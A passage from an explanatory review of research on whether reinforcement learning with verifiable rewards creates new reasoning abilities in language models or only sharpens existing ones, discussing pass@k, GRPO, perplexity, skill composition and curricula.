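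One example shows that a correct answer can hide faulty reasoning. An AIME problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and then placed the crossing point somewhere other than the origin, but it still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

The AI judge is the weak point of this study. Its instructions were to count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it may have rejected some short but valid solutions from the base model. It is also derived from DeepSeek's reasoning models and might favor work in their style. Wen and colleagues checked many of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with the rejections, which helps, but a blind comparison by human graders would be more convincing. For now, the AIME results don't support the claim that base models already solve everything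 their trained versions do.

Programming avoids most of the guessing problem, since a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that starting models caught up on programming problems too, but in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), reinforcement learning on models distilled from R1 raised pass@k on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Wen and colleagues re-tested the 7-billion-parameter version with up to 1,024 attempts, and it stayed ahead of its starting model on most editions of the benchmark.

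A follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), suggests why math and code differ. On AIME 2025, the gain from RL training shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, which the paper attributes to the small range of possible answers. On the latest version of LiveCodeBench it tested, the gain was still 5 points at k = 128. These models had already learned from R1's reasoning, so the results don't show that a base model can learn to solve new problems through RL. But they are evidence against a general rule that RLVR can't widen the coverage of the model it starts from.

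### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

Wen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how rewarding only answers could improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of a model's solutions that have correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after faulty reasoning, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, GRPO gives the two kinds of solution these average scores:

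$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 20% of a model's responses use correct reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning reaches it 10% of the time. Responses with correct reasoning then score about +1.46 on average, and those with faulty reasoning about −0.36. Training favours correct reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

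The derivation assumes that the model already reasons correctly some of the time. It explains why sound reasoning becomes more common, which a defender of elicitation would accept. GRPO also stops favoring sound reasoning early, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and there are none once every answer is right. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model came to answer many of its training questions correctly almost every time, but on a typical question of this kind, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning.

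Reasoning can also look sound but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small instruction-tuned models on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at different points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also checked whether a second model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it could see the question.

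In their main tests, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reasoning's effect on the answer fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and its sufficiency for the second model fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. On those tasks, training improved the model's performance but not its reasoning in text.

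This matters for both sides, because a newly solved problem need not reflect better reasoning, and a judge's approval of the reasoning can't show that the answer depended on it. The worry is probably smaller for competition mathematics. Yu and colleagues found low scores on several tasks that involved operations on grids or bits, which a model may be able to do without writing out the steps. On an advanced geometry task, training made the reasoning matter more.

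### Would the base model have written it?

Yue and colleagues make a further claim, that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's output distribution. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)\Big)$$

where $P(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$, given the question and the text so far. They took two AIME problems and sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model found the trained model's answers no more surprising than the more predictable of its own. A follow-up on ten problems found that the trained model's answers became less surprising to the base model as training went on.

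Two problems, or even ten, are very few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can be low even when a few choices are very unlikely. If the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the other ten a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1.19, close to the 1.11 it would be if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the base model would make all ten of those choices only once in $10^{30}$ tries. Such a case is a real possibility, since Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain from training by changing about 4% of tokens.

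The comparison with distillation is stronger evidence. DeepSeek had distilled R1's reasoning into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they plotted. Reinforcement learning on the same base model did not produce a lead that held at every k. So a 7-billion-parameter model can have wider coverage than this base model, and pass@k can detect the improvement.

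Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, R1. That seems right, but it leaves open where R1 got them. R1 went through a great deal of reinforcement learning, but it also started from a far larger base model than the student did. Distillation may therefore have passed on abilities that R1's base model learned from text, or abilities that reinforcement learning created.

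### How many attempts should count

A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it within 1,024 attempts only about 0.1% of the time. If training raises that chance to 50%, the ability will almost certainly count as created when judged by coverage at k = 1,024, but as elicited if the base model only needed some chance of success.

*AceReason-Nemotron* reported four AIME 2024 problems that its trained model solved within 64 attempts and the starting model did not. Yue and colleagues report on their project page that they kept sampling from the starting model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Whether training made the fourth problem newly solvable therefore depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed.

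On the same page, Yue and colleagues reply to the objection that any model will eventually produce any answer. They argue that the size of the probability matters. If a base model has a one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 chance of producing a solution, reinforcement learning might find it over millions of samples, but at one in ten billion it almost certainly won't.

This is a good reason not to use possibility alone as the test, but it also suggests that 1,024 attempts are too few. If the base model has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a solution on each attempt, that solution would appear in 1,024 attempts about 1% of the time. Yet by Yue and colleagues' own reasoning, training could find and reinforce it.

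### Small models and short runs

Most of the models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, compared with R1-Zero's 671 billion. Yue and colleagues' own training runs lasted up to 450 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400, though steps in the two set-ups are not the same size. DeepSeek had found that its method hardly worked on its own smaller models, so model size may matter.

Yue and colleagues planned to compare R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, but they had to run R1-Zero on their own hardware, at around 50 tokens per second, and gave up on measuring pass@k. At that speed, generating 1,024 answers to each of 30 AIME problems would take nearly eight months if every answer ran to the maximum length.

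As a substitute, they tested Magistral Medium, which the French company Mistral had trained from its Mistral Medium 3 model by reinforcement learning. They describe it as comparable to R1, though Mistral hasn't disclosed its size. With one attempt per problem, it solved about 7 more problems than its starting model on AIME 2024 and 8 more on AIME 2025. The gap narrowed steadily as the number of attempts grew, until little or no advantage remained. This is the best evidence that the pattern extends beyond small models, but it is preliminary and relies on the AIME, where models can guess correct answers.

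Yue and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than many people who cite them. They limit it to "current" RLVR methods, and on the project page they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. In their NeurIPS talk, they narrowed it further, to current RLVR in the open-source community.

They think the limit arises because a language model has far too many possible outputs to explore at random. What it learned from text guides it towards sensible answers, so it earns some rewards, but also keeps it close to what it could already produce. They suggest better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps, and training in which the model uses tools and responds to the results. They leave open whether much more training could enable a model to solve problems its base model could not, which other teams have since tested with longer runs and runs split into stages.

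## Skills built by reinforcement learning

Competition mathematics is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning builds new skills, because nobody can list the methods a base model already knew, and an average score over mixed problems doesn't show which skill produced a gain. Several teams have therefore used artificial tasks whose rules they wrote themselves, so that they can control much of what a model learns before reinforcement learning, including which skills to leave out.

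Some studies of reinforcement learning break problems into steps. An *atomic skill* is the ability to carry out a single step, such as dividing one number by another. A *composed skill* is the ability to combine steps in a way the model has not seen in training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguish composing skills from solving longer problems. A model that has learned to add three numbers and then adds six is only repeating a familiar procedure. To show composition in their sense, it must arrange familiar operations in a new way, on a problem no longer than those it trained on.

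### How better steps can solve a new problem

If a problem takes ten steps and every step must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves it about 0.1% of the time. If training raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this reasoning to explain how reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. If a problem $q$ consists of steps $s_1, \ldots, s_M$, and errors in different steps are independent, then

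$$P(q) \approx P(s_1) \times P(s_2) \times \cdots \times P(s_M)$$

The effect grows quickly with the number of steps. On a twenty-step problem, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in a million to 12%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model would probably solve the ten-step problem at least once but almost certainly not the twenty-step one. Under a coverage test, the first ability would therefore count as elicited and the second as created, even though training improved every step of both problems equally.

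People can agree about what training did and still disagree about what to call it. The trained model is more reliable at single steps it could already do, and it can solve whole problems that were out of reach before. Wang and colleagues call this creation because they define an ability by whether the model can solve the problem. Someone who reserves the word "skill" for a new procedure can accept their mathematics and still call it elicitation.

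To test the idea, they trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on four invented algebraic systems. In one, the model adds moves along a line, with distances written in base 7 using letters for digits. A forward move of "ad" (3) and a backward move of "ef" (33) combine into a backward move of "ec" (30). Training used only single operations, while the test problems chained two to five. Of the problems a model had failed on all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

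The jump is large, but 128 failures are weak evidence that an ability was missing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. The average reward on single operations also started near zero, so training may have taught the models some of the rules, or the answer format, as well as making them more reliable. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

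The formula also doesn't account for joining steps together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with data structures, such as lists and search trees, that a program updates one operation at a time. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on single operations and another on sequences of them, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations improved performance on sequences only a little, and almost not at all when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences and generally maintained or improved it on single operations.

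The clearest case was a structure built in separate branches that later merge. Every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single operations, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task as the problems got longer. He and colleagues explain that one early mistake makes everything after it wrong, and that isolated practice doesn't cover the half-finished states that arise partway through a long problem.

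The two results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues used chains of at most five operations, all of one kind within each system, and their models had plenty of room to improve on each operation. The problems in He and colleagues' study ran up to length 30 and required the model to switch between operations. Improving the individual steps seems to be enough when it is obvious how to combine them.

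### Combinations left out of training

Park and colleagues used the number puzzle Countdown to study how a model joins skills. They removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C or its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the rest. The model still learned to produce the missing patterns, first the three-number version and then the longer ones.

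Before training, the model could already write expressions of these shapes, as expected of a model that has read ordinary arithmetic. But it very rarely used them on the puzzles they solved, even with 512 times the budget used in training. Training taught it to tell when to use them.

After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, models of three sizes also solved 68 to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. Accuracy depended on the structure of the solution as well as its length. When the smallest model gave a four-number answer that divided one number by an expression containing the other three, such as A/(B − C/D), it was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for divisions with two numbers on each side. In A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to dividing A before it has written the complicated expression that follows.

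Park and colleagues decline to say whether this is discovery or sharpening, since what they observed fits both. If the test for creation is a new procedure, this is a modest case of it, because the model learned to choose arrangements of existing operations that its training puzzles had never required.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found composition in a harder task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on six kinds of scene, including rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity, then tested it on scenes that combined two kinds, such as a moving box with gravity. The share of programs that passed every test rose from near zero to 60–70%.

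The same model did much worse on harder scenes, passing 70 to 85% of basic scenes but only single-digit percentages of the hardest ones. It also stayed near zero on new kinds of dynamics, such as starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever. Sun and colleagues suggest that simulations are easy to combine because a programmer can merge the code for different effects. Some of the same researchers had found much weaker transfer in an earlier study of mathematics, where combining skills often requires a new strategy.

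### Problems that earn no reward

Reinforcement learning has difficulty teaching a model new skills. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails, so the hardest problems, which would do most to extend the model's abilities, are the most likely to contribute nothing to training.

Partial rewards are one way around this problem. Sun and colleagues tried them on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a text language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

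Sun and colleagues first trained the model with the usual all-or-nothing reward, and it made no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Improvement stopped after about 100 steps. Hardly any programs passed every test, but the model was now close enough to produce an occasional complete solution. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden success after a long period of apparent failure.

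GRPO's arithmetic helps explain the delay. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, fewer than one puzzle per step gives any training signal. If one in a hundred succeeds, about seven do, so each improvement speeds up the next.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure that a model practically never produced before. But the success is narrow. The puzzles differ mainly in their colour sequence, so a single program design may solve them all. The partial rewards also gave the model guidance that R1-Zero did not get in mathematics, where an answer was simply right or wrong. Even with partial rewards, the model never produced a complete solution on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles.

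A curriculum, which trains the model on easier problems first, can also help it achieve its first successes. Sun and colleagues tried two curricula of similar difficulty on the same puzzles. One included other kinds of pattern matching and led to near-complete mastery. The other had the model treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers, and it hardly helped. The easier problems have to exercise the skills that the target problem requires, and those may be hard to identify when that problem is very unfamiliar.

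Longer training gives rare successes more chances to occur. Sun and colleagues cite NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that a model can learn two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

### A curriculum for competition mathematics

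*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the problems that Yue and colleagues had used. The student model made up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which let the team find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to 20 of these problems, and the student model learned to imitate them before a round of ordinary GRPO. The team repeated the cycle three times, remeasuring difficulty each time.

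Cai and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems, and plotted pass@k for k from 1 to 256. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the starting models, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, they count 538 cases in which a starting model failed a problem on all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, which implies that the models also failed 38 problems they had previously solved.

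The result shows that a lead can persist at large k, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it first appears. The worked solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues already accept can widen a model's coverage. The main comparison doesn't include a model given the worked solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the two effects.

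Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts. The test settings may have stopped it from finishing its answers or presenting them properly, in which case part of the gain could come from fixing those failures. The problem counts also need checking, because the published benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the separate count gives 86.

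The effect on coverage also depends heavily on the starting model, even with the same recipe, which the −0.5 average doesn't show. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the curriculum's 33.3%, but it cut Llama's pass@256 on MATH from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### What the model must already have

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, controlled which skills the model had before reinforcement learning. They wrote biographies of invented people and used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two atomic skills: recalling facts from the biographies and reading new facts from the prompt. The composed task required both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner. The model would have to remember who the partner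 is and what the partner does.

After learning the two skills separately, the model correctly answered 24 to 35% of questions that combined them, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were. Reinforcement learning on combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy, and it still outperformed the starting model when both had 512 attempts. A model that had learned only one of the skills improved much less.

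Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model directly on composed questions. It reached 90% accuracy on familiar types of question but only 18% on questions involving relationships it hadn't seen in training. Reinforcement learning then improved its first-attempt accuracy, but the model from before reinforcement learning did just as well when both were given 32 attempts. High starting accuracy can't be the only reason for this, because versions fine-tuned on fewer composed questions started at about the same level as the model with both atomic skills and still gained very little from reinforcement learning.

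Reinforcement learning can't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports an experiment with chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes a tension with work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to apply one function to the result of another.

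Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile such findings by measuring two things before training: whether the model can perform each step, and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. If it can do both, reinforcement learning mainly amplifies abilities it already has. If it can perform the steps but rarely completes a solution, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, provided some attempts succeed. If it can't perform the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that performed every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of examples combining the steps was enough to start learning.

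The same limit applies to individual steps, as Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, show. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that include a certain useful step, $\Delta$ the amount by which the step raises the chance of success, and $R$ the overall success rate. The step's share among successful answers is then higher than $p$ by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\Delta}{R}$$

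Suppose a fraction $p$ = 1% of a model's answers include a particular reasoning step, and that these answers succeed half the time while the others succeed 10% of the time. The step then appears in about 4.8% of successful answers, so rewarding those answers makes it more common. If $p$ were zero, rewarding successful answers would not make the step more common, however useful it would be.

R1-Zero started without any fine-tuning, which may matter. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to partly trained base models and found gains even at large k. When the models were fine-tuned first, reinforcement learning led mainly to sharpening. But many of the models Yue and colleagues tested had also skipped fine-tuning, so skipping it doesn't always lead to gains at large k.

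### Old skills in new places

Artificial tasks let researchers identify which skills are new, but they are less realistic than practical ones. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that do practical computing tasks by typing commands and reading the results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They used GPT-5.4 to record which of 60 skills, such as running tests or installing software, the model used on each of 589 tasks.

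Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare. Which skills appeared together also changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between before and after. However, the model changed which skills it used on which tasks. When Yao and colleagues compared tasks by the skills used on each, the correlation between before and after was only 0.27. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly reorganised skills the model already had.

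The method would tend to favour that conclusion because it can detect only the 60 skills on a fixed list. It also records whether a skill appeared, but not how well the model carried it out. Two runs of the same model would differ somewhat, so training may not account for all of the change between tasks.

Two other results from the study support their interpretation. Habits such as checking work before finishing, or avoiding repeated commands, predicted success much better than the list of skills. After reinforcement learning, habits scored 0.74 and skills about 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Training only on debugging and system administration tasks also raised the success rate on numerical tasks from 45.5% to 57.6%, which suggests that the model had learned general habits.

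However, a habit that predicts success may not cause it. When Yao and colleagues added a reward for checking before finishing, the model checked more often but performed no better overall. Penalizing the model for repeating itself did improve performance.
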